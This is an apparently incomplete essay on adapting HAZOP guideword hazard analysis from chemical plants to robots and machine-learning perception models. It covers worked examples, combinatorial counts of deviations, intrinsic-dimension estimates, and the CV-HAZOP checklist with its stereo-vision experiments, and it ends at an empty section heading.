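# Guideword hazard analysis and the combinatorial explosion of input deviations in high-dimensional models

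## What a guideword analysis does and why it stays finite for a pipe

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review that searches a design for hazards by asking how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. The team applies a short list of prompts, called guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to the properties, or parameters, of each part. This gives deviations such as "no flow" and "more pressure". For each deviation, the team writes down what could cause it, what would follow and what someone should do about it.

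The method comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page of the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI concluded in the early 1960s that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who took part, and asked its method-study experts for a formal procedure. In 1963 a team of three met regularly over several months to go through the design of a new phenol plant, according to Miller and Lakhani's *PHAs* (2025), an article on process hazard analyses, the family of methods that includes HAZOP. Chemical companies widely adopted the procedure after the Flixborough disaster of 1974, which killed 28 people at a British chemical works. Engineers have since applied it to software, railways, medical devices and draft contracts.

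Some safety engineers now want to use guideword analysis on machine-learning models that take in images, text or sensor readings. A pipe has a handful of parameters, while a single camera image can have millions of pixel values. How the method must change to be useful on such an input, and how thorough it would still be, depend on why it works for a pipe.

### The procedure

The team starts from a full description of the system. For a chemical plant, this is usually a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every line, vessel, valve and gauge. The team divides the system into nodes, each small enough that somebody can state what it is for. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), uses the same scheme but calls a node a "part" and a parameter a "property". Nodes should be smaller where the system is complex or the risk looks high than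 in a simple, low-risk system.

Each node has a design intent, which IEC defines as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies for its properties. Each guideword names a way to negate or distort that intent. Seven are basic, and four more deal with time and order.

| Guideword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens |
| More | A quantity is too high |
| Less | A quantity is too low |
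| As well as | The intent happens, and something else with it |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intent happens |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead |
| Early | Too soon by the clock |
| Late | Too late by the clock |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence |
| After | Too late in a sequence |

Five to eight people usually take part, according to the *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a manual from the NSW Department of Planning, an Australian state government department. For a new chemical plant, they might be the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers and the manager who will run it, led by an independent chairperson who has run such studies before. The designer explains the first line on the drawing, and the chairperson takes the group through the guidewords one by one. After the last guideword, someone highlights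 the line on the drawing and the group moves to the next line. The purpose of the meeting is to find problems, and the manual advises the group to put off solving the difficult ones. It also notes that the work becomes tedious and recommends half-day sessions.

### One node, worked through

ASEMS Online gives the example of a tanker refuelling a ship at sea. The node is the hose connection between the two, with its pump, filter and hand valves. The design intent is to move fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank. Flow should be 500 litres per minute, pressure at the pump outlet at most 3 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure), and temperature that of the surroundings. Composition belongs on the list as a fourth parameter, with clean fuel oil as its normal value.

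Four parameters and seven guidewords make 28 pairs. Not all of them mean anything. A team might sort them like this:

| Guideword | Flow | Pressure | Temperature | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | no transfer | no pressure at pump outlet | discard | discard |
| More | above 500 litres per minute | above 3 barg | hotter than surroundings | discard |
| Less | below 500 litres per minute | too low to move the fuel | colder than surroundings | discard |
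| As well as | foaming | discard | discard | contamination, e.g. water |
| Part of | discard | discard | discard | a component missing |
| Reverse | backflow | discard | discard | discard |
| Other than | fuel goes to the wrong tank | discard | discard | wrong fuel |

Fourteen pairs remain after the meaningless and redundant ones are removed. "No temperature" is meaningless because everything has a temperature; Primatech's *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018), a white paper from a process-safety consultancy, uses the same example. "Part of flow" repeats "less flow", and "no composition" describes an empty hose, which "no flow" already covers. Other pairs need rewording before anyone can discuss them. "As well as flow" makes sense only as a question about what else could happen while the fluid is moving. Primatech offers two answers, a chemical reaction and foaming. A team looking at fuel oil in a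 hose would probably drop the reaction and keep the foaming.

Another team would sort the table a little differently. Primatech holds that no set of interpretations is the correct one, that one pair of guideword and parameter can give several deviations, and that different pairs can give the same deviation. Still, most published grids largely agree on the easy pairs. The grid in Borrelli's *HAZOP* (2015), a chapter of a risk assessment textbook, also has only two entries for temperature, high and low. IEC expects some cells to be empty and the study leader to mark the applicable pairs beforehand to save the group's time.

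The team now takes a surviving pair and fills in a row of the worksheet. This one, slightly shortened, is the first in the refuelling example:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Hand valve at the pump inlet closed | No fuel moves; the starved pump may break and leak into the sea, with a fire if something ignites the leak | Operators' training; a local stop button | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump when it runs dry |

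"No flow" has two more causes, a closed valve on the outlet side and a blocked line or filter, and each gets its own row. Under "reverse flow", the team finds that fuel could siphon back when somebody disconnects the hose, and asks for a non-return valve. Under "more flow", a burst hose or pipe would discharge fuel into the sea and possibly cause a fire. The hoses can take 7 barg and the pump delivers at most 3, which is a comfortable margin, but the team still asks for a spill response procedure and a review of the ship's fire-fighting equipment. Many rows end with no action. For example, in the NSW Department of Planning's sample study of a unit that distils waste kerosene, the entry for low flow in the feed line ends with "Not a problem".

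### Why the list stays short

The analysis stays manageable because the node has few parameters, each parameter has a known normal value, and the team mostly considers deviations one at a time.

Primatech counts flow, temperature, pressure and composition as parameters almost always worth examining, and adds level, viscosity or phase depending on the node. A team may also include timing, location or the order of steps, which might bring the list to a dozen parameters, still few enough to fit on one page. Each node adds its own pairs to the total rather than multiplying it, so a hundred nodes like the hose would give 2,800 pairs, which is tedious but feasible for a team to work through. The results depend heavily on which parameters the team chooses. IEC calls that choice to some extent subjective, and says the results are comprehensive only if the properties cover every aspect of the design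 intent and the guidewords cover every possible deviation. Primatech complains that teams often just pick parameters from a checklist, and thinks they probably miss scenarios as a result.

The normal values matter because "more" is meaningless unless there is a quantity to exceed. If the normal flow is 500 litres per minute, everyone on the team knows what too much and too little are, and the instrument engineer can say which gauge would show it. Because these values come from the designer, IEC says the worth of a study depends on how complete and accurate the design description is, and has the team revise a faulty description before the examination begins.

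Considering deviations one at a time is the most contestable of the three. Each cell of the grid combines one guideword with one parameter, so no cell covers "more pressure while the fuel is contaminated". The hose's fourteen deviations would make 91 pairs and 364 triples, minus any that exclude one another, which is more than a team of eight would meet to review. ASEMS Online lists the focus on single failures as a disadvantage of the method and suggests that combinations may need a more detailed technique such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the sets of failures that could cause it.

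Protecting against each failure alone also makes the joint failure less likely, but Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* argues that this is not enough to deal with combinations. Its example is a pair of distillation columns whose level controllers fail together and send more liquid downstream than the equipment there may be able to handle. If one engineer entered the wrong set point in both, more reliable controllers would not have helped. The joint failure is also worse than either failure alone, so it may deserve safeguards that neither would justify. Miller and Lakhani, who are safety consultants, describe teams that dismiss such scenarios as "double jeopardy", although catastrophic incidents have rarely had a single initiating event. These objections seem right. Considering deviations one at a time saves effort, and this is tolerable in a plant where other methods can pick up the combinations.

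### Robots, and a known risk of explosion

Engineers knew that the list of deviations could grow too long well before neural networks became a concern. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, says that HAZOP suffers from combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. Guiochet adapts the method to robots that work next to people or touch them. These robots have no pipes, so he takes the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a graphical notation that software engineers use to describe what a system does.

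Three kinds of diagram supply the parameters. A use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages between person and robot, where a push on a handle counts as a message. A state machine shows the robot's modes and the events that switch it between them. Guiochet adapts the guidewords to each kind of diagram. For a condition, "no" means that the robot never checks it, and "other than" means that the robot takes it to be true when it is false, or the reverse.

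One of the robots is MIRAS, a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. The robot should be in front of the patient before the standing-up task starts. Applying the guideword "No" to this condition gives a deviation in which the robot is in the wrong place when the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall. The task has nine conditions, and six guidewords apply to each, so it has 54 possible deviations.

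Guiochet reports totals for three projects. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI both concerned a robot arm on a mobile base that shares a workplace with people.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations analysed, use cases | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Deviations analysed, sequence diagrams | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Of both, deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Of both, deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
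| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

State machines, which only the MIRAS analyst examined, added another 215 deviations. Guiochet concludes that there was no explosion, and each study took less than half a month of one person's work. That conclusion is fair, but the procedure also produces many deviations that are of no use. In SAPHARI the analyst went through 2,520 deviations and could interpret about 6 per cent of them. Many of the useful ones identified the same hazard. In MIRAS, the hazard of a patient falling because the robot upset their balance came up 51 times in the use cases alone.

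The totals stayed low partly because Guiochet kept the diagrams simple. Guiochet limited state machines to a few elements, because a detailed design diagram could cause a combinatorial explosion, and advised against some of UML's more elaborate constructions. The diagrams and tables also leave out the surroundings. Guiochet acknowledges that the same scenario might have different deviations and consequences in bright and dim light, and calls this an open issue. Going through SAPHARI's list once for each of two light levels would have doubled it to 5,040 rows, and including dust or glare would have added more.

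Light is central to a learned perception model, though it is a side issue for a walking frame that reacts to a push on its handles. A learned perception model is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images or other sensor readings into conclusions such as "pedestrian ahead". It learns the rules that lead from pixels to conclusion from a large number of training examples, rather than from rules written by engineers. Designers therefore have no drawing that specifies what value each pixel should have.

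Engineers can write down an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend the system to work. For a driverless shuttle, these might be daylight, no snow, mapped streets and speeds below 40 kilometres per hour. The domain partly serves the same purpose for the surroundings as the design intent does for a hose, because it sets limits to which analysts can apply guidewords, giving deviations such as "less light" or "more snow". But it doesn't set a normal value for any pixel, and the model can still produce a wrong output for an image from well inside the domain.

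## How the number of deviations grows for images, text and fused sensors

A guideword analysis of a camera image runs into three difficulties. An image has a huge number of raw values. None of those values has an intended level, so applying "more" or "less" to one of them means nothing. Deviations can also occur together, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parameters. The same difficulties arise for text and for fused sensors, where a system merges readings from several instruments into one representation of its surroundings. Choosing better parameters deals with the first two difficulties but not with the growth in combinations.

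### Counting raw inputs

A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels is small by the standards of any recent camera. It has 307,200 pixels, and each can take one of 256 levels of brightness. The number of possible images is therefore 256^307,200, or about 10^739,811. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, a guideword analysis of computer vision, give this figure to explain why nobody can check a vision algorithm by trying every image. For comparison, the universe has about 10^78 atoms, according to Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*

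Text has fewer positions but more options at each. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a passage of 100 tokens has 50,000^100 possible forms, or about 10^470. One of the models used to measure the predictability of English in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a larger vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which average 4.79 characters on ordinary web text. A hundred of these tokens make a short paragraph, and there are about 10^500 possible paragraphs of that length.

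With several sensors, the sizes of the raw input spaces multiply, so their exponents add. If one camera can produce 10^739,811 different images, two cameras with the same image size can produce about 10^1,479,623 different pairs.

These figures count possible inputs, but the number of rows in a HAZOP study depends on the number of parameters. The flow in the refuelling hose can take infinitely many values, yet a single row for "more flow" covers everything above 500 litres per minute. If a team treated each pixel as a parameter and used only the seven basic guidewords, it would have 2,150,400 single deviations to discuss, before considering any combinations. If each took five minutes, an assumption made only for the arithmetic, the study would last 179,200 hours. At one four-hour session every working day, or roughly 960 hours a year, the team would need about 187 years.

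### A pixel has no intended value

The team would also have no basis for discussing a single pixel's deviations. In the guideword table of Zendel and colleagues, "more" means an increase above the expected level, but a single pixel has no expected level. The pixel in row 200, column 310 might have a brightness of 117 because it shows tarmac, 230 because a white van has pulled in, or 15 because it shows the van's tyre. In all three cases the camera works properly and the scene is ordinary. The team could not fill in the consequence column either, because the effect of raising one pixel's brightness by 40 levels depends on the other 307,199 pixels.

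An exception is a pixel stuck at zero, which is faulty whatever the scene, and a team could reasonably put it on a worksheet. But the designer intended a relation between the light that falls on the sensor and the number that comes out, and that relation is a property of the camera. "No response to light" is therefore a deviation of the camera, and one row can cover all its pixels.

For the hose, the team could use the intended value to sort an unlimited range of flows into a few groups whose members have similar causes and consequences. Software testers call such a group an equivalence class and test one member of each. Zendel and colleagues would like to do this for images, but they ask how anyone could mathematically describe all the images that show a tree, or all those that do not show a car. Ranges of pixel values don't help, because a tree in shade and the same tree in sun can differ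 at nearly every pixel, while pictures with and without a distant pedestrian may differ at only a few dozen.

The guidewords "more" and "less" apply no better to single tokens than to single pixels. The word "not" in position 40 isn't too much or too little of anything. Whether a word is odd there depends on the rest of the text, possibly on text far away. Scheibner and colleagues found that English becomes steadily more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, which implies direct dependencies across several pages.

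Even a complete message may not be enough to determine whether a command is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) deals with software that accepts or refuses commands typed in ordinary language to industrial controllers. An order to open a valve might be harmless when the vessel behind it is empty but dangerous when the vessel is under pressure. If the model receives only the text, the two cases look identical but require opposite answers, and studying the wording cannot distinguish them. In the audit the paper proposes, the auditor records such a pair, adds the plant's rules and then its state to the model's input, and finally swaps the two states to check that the answers change with them. A guideword team has to do something similar at the start, because the parameter that has an intended value may not be in the input at all.

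### Most possible inputs are noise

One objection to these large numbers is that hardly any of the images will ever reach a camera. Pixels chosen at random almost always give grey static. Lin and colleagues argue that the pictures, sounds and texts people care about are an exponentially tiny fraction of all possible ones, and that this is part of why neural networks of a practical size can learn from them. If so, the relevant number of images is far smaller than 10^739,811.

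Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to estimate the probability of any 64 by 64 pixel greyscale image. They estimated that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images are natural. A random array therefore has about one chance in 10^4,680 of being a natural image.

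For text, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a language model to measure how surprising each token was, given the ones before it, in 925 Reddit stories. The average was 2.56 nats (a unit of information), the same uncertainty as a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens. Over 100 tokens, that gives roughly 10^111 typical passages, which is far fewer than the 10^470 that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows but still far too many to list.

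Counting dimensions looks more promising than counting images. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many variables it would take to describe the images in a dataset. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. Doubling the distance would double the number of neighbours if the images lay along a line and quadruple it if they lay on a sheet, so the rate of growth gives the dimension. For ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 raw values, they estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. For artificial images made by varying ten numbers, the estimates were around ten.

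A HAZOP with forty-three parameters would be manageable. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a set of low-light images, describes the dimension as reflecting the number of independent factors of variation in the data. Those factors might be fog, light, distance and so on, though that is only an interpretation. Even without it, the result makes it more reasonable to describe a scene with a few dozen parameters when the image has hundreds of thousands of values. It also means that a team can leave out nearly all of the raw input space, except the static that a broken sensor might produce.

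The figure is uncertain. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), later work showed that estimates of this type are severely too low. A newer method gives 66 dimensions for a handwritten 1 and 152 for a handwritten 9, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for a whole collection of handwritten digits. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that eight methods gave estimates from about 8 to 85 for the same pictures of the digit 1. Guth and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct number. In their model, the dimension around an image depends on the image and on how closely one looks. It is low for a small object on a blank background and close to the full 4,096 for dense texture.

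Even an exact figure would give only the number of variables, without identifying them. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) states the usual assumption that natural data lie on "unknown" low-dimensional surfaces, which leaves the directions along those surfaces unlabelled. The survey includes one case where the variables are known, a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ in camera position (two variables) and lighting (one). The eight methods gave estimates from 3.5 to 26 dimensions. To write "less light" on a worksheet for these pictures, an analyst would already have to know that the lighting varied.

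Natural images can also be unsafe inputs, such as a photograph of low sun on a wet road or of a child half hidden by a parked car. With a boundary around natural images, a team would know which inputs to expect, but most of the deviations it wants to find are inside that boundary. I therefore think the small size of the natural region is a reason to try to name parameters, but it doesn't provide them.

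### Combinations remain

Naming the parameters removes much of the difficulty. A team can discuss a semantic parameter of the scene, such as fog density, and the operational design domain can give it a normal range. "More fog" then has a meaning, and a single row covers an enormous number of pixel arrays. The remaining difficulty is the number of combinations of deviations that can occur together.

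Let P be the number of parameters and G the number of guidewords. There are P × G single deviations. To combine k deviations, the team picks k different parameters, which it can do in C(P,k) ways, and assigns one of the G guidewords to each, so there are C(P,k) × G^k combinations. If at most one guideword applies to each parameter, every parameter is either normal or deviates in one of G ways, so the whole system has (G + 1)^P joint states, including the one with no deviations.

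The table shows this calculation for the hose, with its four parameters and seven guidewords, and for the 52 parameters and 17 guidewords that Zendel and colleagues used for computer vision. The last column is again based on five minutes per entry.

| Deviations at once | Formula | Hose | Computer vision | Team time, computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | P × G | 28 | 884 | 74 hours |
| Two | C(P,2) × G^2 | 294 | 383,214 | 31,935 hours |
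| Three | C(P,3) × G^3 | 1,372 | 108,577,300 | about 9 million hours |
| Any number, including none | (G + 1)^P | 4,096 | about 2 × 10^65 | about 1.6 × 10^64 hours |

Reviewing the single deviations would take about 19 half-day sessions, which is ordinary for a HAZOP. At one session every working day, the pairs would take 33 years and the triples more than 9,000 years.

The hose has far fewer joint states than the total suggests, because only 14 of its 28 pairs of guideword and parameter were meaningful: six for flow, three for pressure, two for temperature and three for composition. That leaves 7 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 336 joint states, including the normal one, which a team could review, though the work would be tedious. Removing meaningless pairs doesn't make the vision system's total manageable, because the exponent is 52.

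Examining every pair of deviations is impractical even under more favourable assumptions. At thirty seconds each, the pairs would still take over three years. If half of the single deviations turned out to be meaningless, as they did for the hose, about a quarter of the pairs would remain, which is eight years' work. Zendel and colleagues advise against redundant guidewords because the length of a study is proportional to their number. The number of pairs grows with the square of that number, so cutting guidewords shortens a study of pairs even more. Using only the seven basic guidewords would leave 64,974 pairs, but these would still take more than five years of sessions, and the team would have given up every guideword about space and time.

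Fused sensors follow the same formula. If each of s sensors is either healthy or in one of d degraded states, there are (d + 1)^s joint states. A vehicle with eight sensors, each of which might be blocked, noisy or late, has 24 single deviations, which a team could discuss in an afternoon, but 4^8 = 65,536 joint states.

Driving conditions multiply the number of cases again. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider 20 conditions with three possible values each. These divide the inputs into 3^20, or 3,486,784,401, cells, each containing all the inputs with the same values for the 20 conditions. Examining every sensor state in every cell would mean about 2 × 10^14 cases. Cheng and colleagues propose the weaker goal of t-wise coverage, which requires every combination of values of any t conditions to appear in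 at least one test. For pairs, there are only 1,710 such combinations.

Neural networks face a similar problem. A function of n inputs with v values each could need v^n separate numbers to specify, but a network manages with roughly v × n. Lin and colleagues call this a "combinatorial swindle" and argue that it works because of physics, since values in natural data tend to interact a few at a time and mostly with their neighbours. A team that considers deviations one at a time makes a similar simplification, examining P × G cases instead of (G + 1)^P for P parameters and G guidewords. This is sound if the effect of fog with glare follows from the separate effects of fog and glare, which may well not be true for a vision model.

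A second reason for leaving combinations out of a chemical plant's analysis is that they seldom happen. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, estimates the chance of two independent causes occurring at nearly the same time at about one in 10,000 per year. Road conditions coincide more often because they last for hours and often share a cause. If it rains for a tenth of the year and is dark for half of it, and the two are independent, a vehicle that is always on the road meets rain in the dark for about 440 hours a year. The wet surface then reflects oncoming headlights, which adds glare.

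## Replacing pixels with physical and scene parameters

The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords that gave 884 single deviations come from CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015. The parameters describe the lamps, air, objects and camera that produce the pixels, not the pixels themselves, so "more" and "less" have a meaning for most of them. Two methods from 2022 instead apply guidewords to the objects that a vehicle's perception system reports, and one of them also applies guidewords to the steps engineers take to build the model.

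### Following the light

Zendel and colleagues wanted a list of hazards that would serve any vision algorithm, so they drew up a general model of how information travels from a scene to a result, rather than dividing a particular system into nodes. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, and strikes an object, which may reflect it onto other objects. Some of the light reaches the camera, whose optics and electronics turn it into digital data. The algorithm extracts information from the data. Something can distort or destroy information at each step, and the team calls any feature of a scene or camera that does so, such as glare, a visual hazard.

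The model has seven "locations" that serve as nodes: light sources, the medium, individual objects, relations between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Relations between objects need a separate location because one object can hide another or be reflected in it. The analysts record each hazard at the location where it first arises. A lamp that is too bright belongs under light sources, even though the effect appears only later, in an overexposed image.

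Each location has its own parameters. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum (roughly, its colour), texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. A light source's parameters include number, position, area, spectrum and intensity. In the thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, which reprints a longer 2017 version of the study, Zendel (2023) warns that too few parameters leave gaps in the analysis, while too many add effort and repetition.

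Seven of the guidewords are the basic ones used for chemical plants. The other ten cover space and time, and include "where else", "close or remote", "faster or slower" and "spatial periodic". The last means that something repeats at regular intervals. Applied to object positions, it gives a row of identical objects, such as fence posts, which an algorithm may confuse with one another.

Unlike the hose's parameters, these have no normal values. No designer has specified a sunlight level for a general vision algorithm, and it has no operational design domain, so "more intensity" in CV-HAZOP means only that a light source is stronger than expected. Anyone who uses the list for a real task must first state the algorithm's purpose and the conditions in which it should work.

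### Why 884 pairs gave 947 entries

The analysis took a year. At least three of the study's four authors worked on each location separately, then compared results. Outside specialists also contributed, and Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger put the number of experts at nine in a short summary of the project. For each pair of guideword and parameter, they looked for at least one meaning, then worked out the consequences and any resulting hazard. They kept a pair if any of them could interpret it. This produced 947 unique and meaningful entries.

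Four of them look like this, slightly shortened. The numbers are the identifiers in the published checklist.

| ID | Location and parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Light source, intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Too much light in the scene | Overexposure of lit objects |
| 445 | Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | The algorithm cannot reliably match points on it between two images |
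| 706 | Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | Reflections are larger than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
| 1123 | Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | The sensor captures less light | Underexposure hides details |

About half of the hose's pairs turned out to be meaningless, but the vision study ended with more entries than pairs. This is mainly because one pair can have several meanings, and one meaning can have several consequences. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "more" applied to the number of light sources gives one entry for overexposure and another for too few shadows, which can mislead an algorithm that relies on shadows. "In front of" applied to a light source's position can mean that one lamp stands in front of another or that a lamp is in the camera's view, and these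 two meanings take up six rows. The count of 17 guidewords is also a little low, because five are doubles such as "faster or slower", whose halves have separate rows. Counting the halves separately would give 22 guidewords and 1,144 pairs.

Not every pair produced a useful entry. The position of a light source has 43 rows, of which three contain only the word "MISSING" and several others refer to another row. Zendel gives the length of the published checklist as 1,470 entries, and rows like these probably explain much of the difference from 947. The spatial and temporal guidewords produced fewer meanings than the basic ones. "Close" and "remote", for example, don't apply to a camera's electronics. Some pairs produced meanings that are irrelevant to driving, such as a row for "faster" in which a light source moves so quickly that its colour shifts.

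The method also cannot complete one row of the checklist. The entry for several light sources forming a regular pattern contains only a note that the consequences and hazards depend on the "combined" parameter. The analysts couldn't state the deviation's effect without knowing the value of something else. A few entries contain simple combinations, such as strong and weak lamps in the same scene, because the guideword "as well as" leads to them. But the checklist doesn't systematically cover combinations such as fog with a short exposure.

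### The stereo-vision test

Zendel and colleagues applied the checklist to stereo vision, which measures distance with two cameras side by side. For each pixel in the left image, the algorithm looks for the pixel in the right image that shows the same point in the scene. The sideways shift between them, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points. A blank white wall is difficult because any patch of it matches many others.

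The team first specified that the algorithm should work indoors and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain. To keep the exercise small, they assumed greyscale images, perfectly synchronised cameras and no use of earlier frames, which ruled out many entries about time. Six vision experts, some new to the checklist, then sorted the 947 entries. They judged 289 (31 per cent) relevant and 552 (58 per cent) not applicable. They could not decide on the other 106 (11 per cent) from existing test images alone.

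Next, the experts searched for the 289 hazards in three datasets that researchers commonly use to compare stereo algorithms.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard appeared in more than one dataset, the three together would contain only 167 relevant hazards (58 per cent), so at least 122 were absent from all three. Most of the hazards found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or occlusion. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing. Identifying these gaps is probably the checklist's most practical use, because each missing entry describes a picture that somebody could take. The percentages overstate coverage, though, since a single image was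 enough to count a hazard as present, however mild it was.

The next experiment tested whether the marked hazards actually make matching harder. The experts drew an outline around the part of an image where they saw a hazard. The team then ran six stereo algorithms and measured the error rate inside four kinds of mask:

- "shape", the area inside the expert's outline;
- "box", a rectangle centred on the same spot;
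- "rand", a rectangle of the same size in a random place;
- "all", the whole image except a strip at the left edge.

The error rate for a mask is the number of wrong pixels divided by the number of pixels in the mask whose true disparity is known. A pixel is wrong if the algorithm's disparity for it is missing or off by more than two pixels.

The random rectangles are the important control. Small areas might give unusual error rates because of their size, and the images in which experts found hazards might be harder throughout. In either case, the random rectangles would also show higher error rates. The ordinary box tests whether the exact outline matters.

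In the 2015 study, the error rate in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image across all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The random rectangles gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the difficulty came from the places the experts had marked. The 2017 version drew 100 random rectangles for each annotation, revised the range to 1.07 to 2.31, and added a test of statistical significance.

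The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two masks on the same image pairs. For each pair, the analyst subtracts one mask's error rate from the other's. The analyst then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives each rank the sign of its difference. If neither mask is harder, the signed ranks should add up to roughly zero. Dividing their sum W by its standard deviation, √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6) for N non-zero differences, gives z. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level.

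| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI | z, outlined area against whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Census block matching | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 5.95 |
| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 4.89 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.87 |

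The middle columns give the error rate in the outlined areas divided by the rate for the whole image. For the six algorithms together, z was 9.64 between outlined areas and whole images. It was only −1.10 between whole images and random rectangles, as expected of a working control. The outlines were also significantly harder than the boxes.

Cross-scale cost aggregation showed no statistically significant effect in any comparison. Its errors nearly doubled in the marked areas of Middlebury 2014 but hardly rose in those of KITTI, which supplied 62 of the 98 image pairs with marked hazards. That may be why the combined result was so weak, but the algorithm may also be less sensitive to these hazards. Zendel notes that the older and faster algorithms tended to show the strongest effects.

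The KITTI results are less reliable than the others. A laser scanner measured KITTI's true distances, and laser scanners, like cameras, work poorly on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. Only 37 per cent of the pixels in KITTI's outlined areas had a known distance, compared with more than 90 per cent in both Middlebury datasets. The scoring may therefore have left out some of the worst errors.

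The experiment is good evidence that the marked areas are difficult. It is weaker evidence for the guidewords, because no second group of experts marked the same images without the checklist, and anyone who works on stereo vision already knows that blank walls and reflections cause trouble. The experiment also doesn't show what proportion of all the errors fell inside the marked areas, so the checklist could be right about every hazard it lists and still omit a serious one.

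### From classical matchers to learned networks

All six algorithms were classical matchers, in which programmers write the rules for comparing patches of two images. The result may therefore not apply to neural networks, which may perform well on hazards that are common in their training data and badly on others.

A follow-up study, also from 2017 and reprinted in Zendel's thesis, included one learned matcher, MC-CNN, which uses a neural network to decide whether two patches show the same thing. The researchers sorted image pairs by the proportion of wrong pixels. For every algorithm, including MC-CNN, pairs containing hazards were more common among those with more wrong pixels. This is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one network and one task, and compares whole images, so something else in a picture could have caused the errors. Zendel later used the checklist to build WildDash,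 a collection of road scenes for testing programs that label every pixel.

The follow-up also changed the checklist because, as the researchers acknowledged, different analysts could interpret the same general entry in considerably different ways. They started again with about 750 general entries, discussed 350 of them, and ended with 117 written specifically for stereo vision. For example, "object has no reflectance" became a well-lit scene containing a very dark object without texture or shading. Each hazard also had to affect a reasonably large part of the image, such as one sixty-fourth, in an area where the true distances were known.

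KITTI contained 14 of the 117 hazards on the new list, or 12 per cent, down from 26 per cent on the old list, even though the follow-up also examined a second KITTI dataset. The drop came from changes to the list and the counting rules. Coverage percentages like these can be used to compare datasets judged against the same list, but they don't measure how much of the world a dataset covers.

The specific wording made the gaps easier to act on. Of the 117 hazards, the researchers found 48 in at least one of the datasets they examined and 50 in none. The missing hazards included a cracked lens, a camera slightly out of focus, and two lenses with different patterns of dirt. Mismatched dirt matters particularly for stereo vision because the algorithm depends on the two images looking alike.

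CV-HAZOP's parameters describe light well but a learned model's mistakes poorly. Suppose a network labels a person in a carnival costume as a statue, even though the photograph is sharp and well exposed. The light carried all the information the network needed. The nearest entries are "object is more complex than expected" and, under the algorithm, "models are incomplete", which leads to missed or wrong detections. The second entry could describe nearly any gap in a network's training data, so it does little to help an analyst find a particular one.

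The checklist also stops at the algorithm's output, so it puts an overexposed hedge and an overexposed child under the same entry. Zendel explains that "hazard" here mostly means a loss of data quality, whereas in classical safety work it can mean injury or death.

### Applying guidewords to what the system reports

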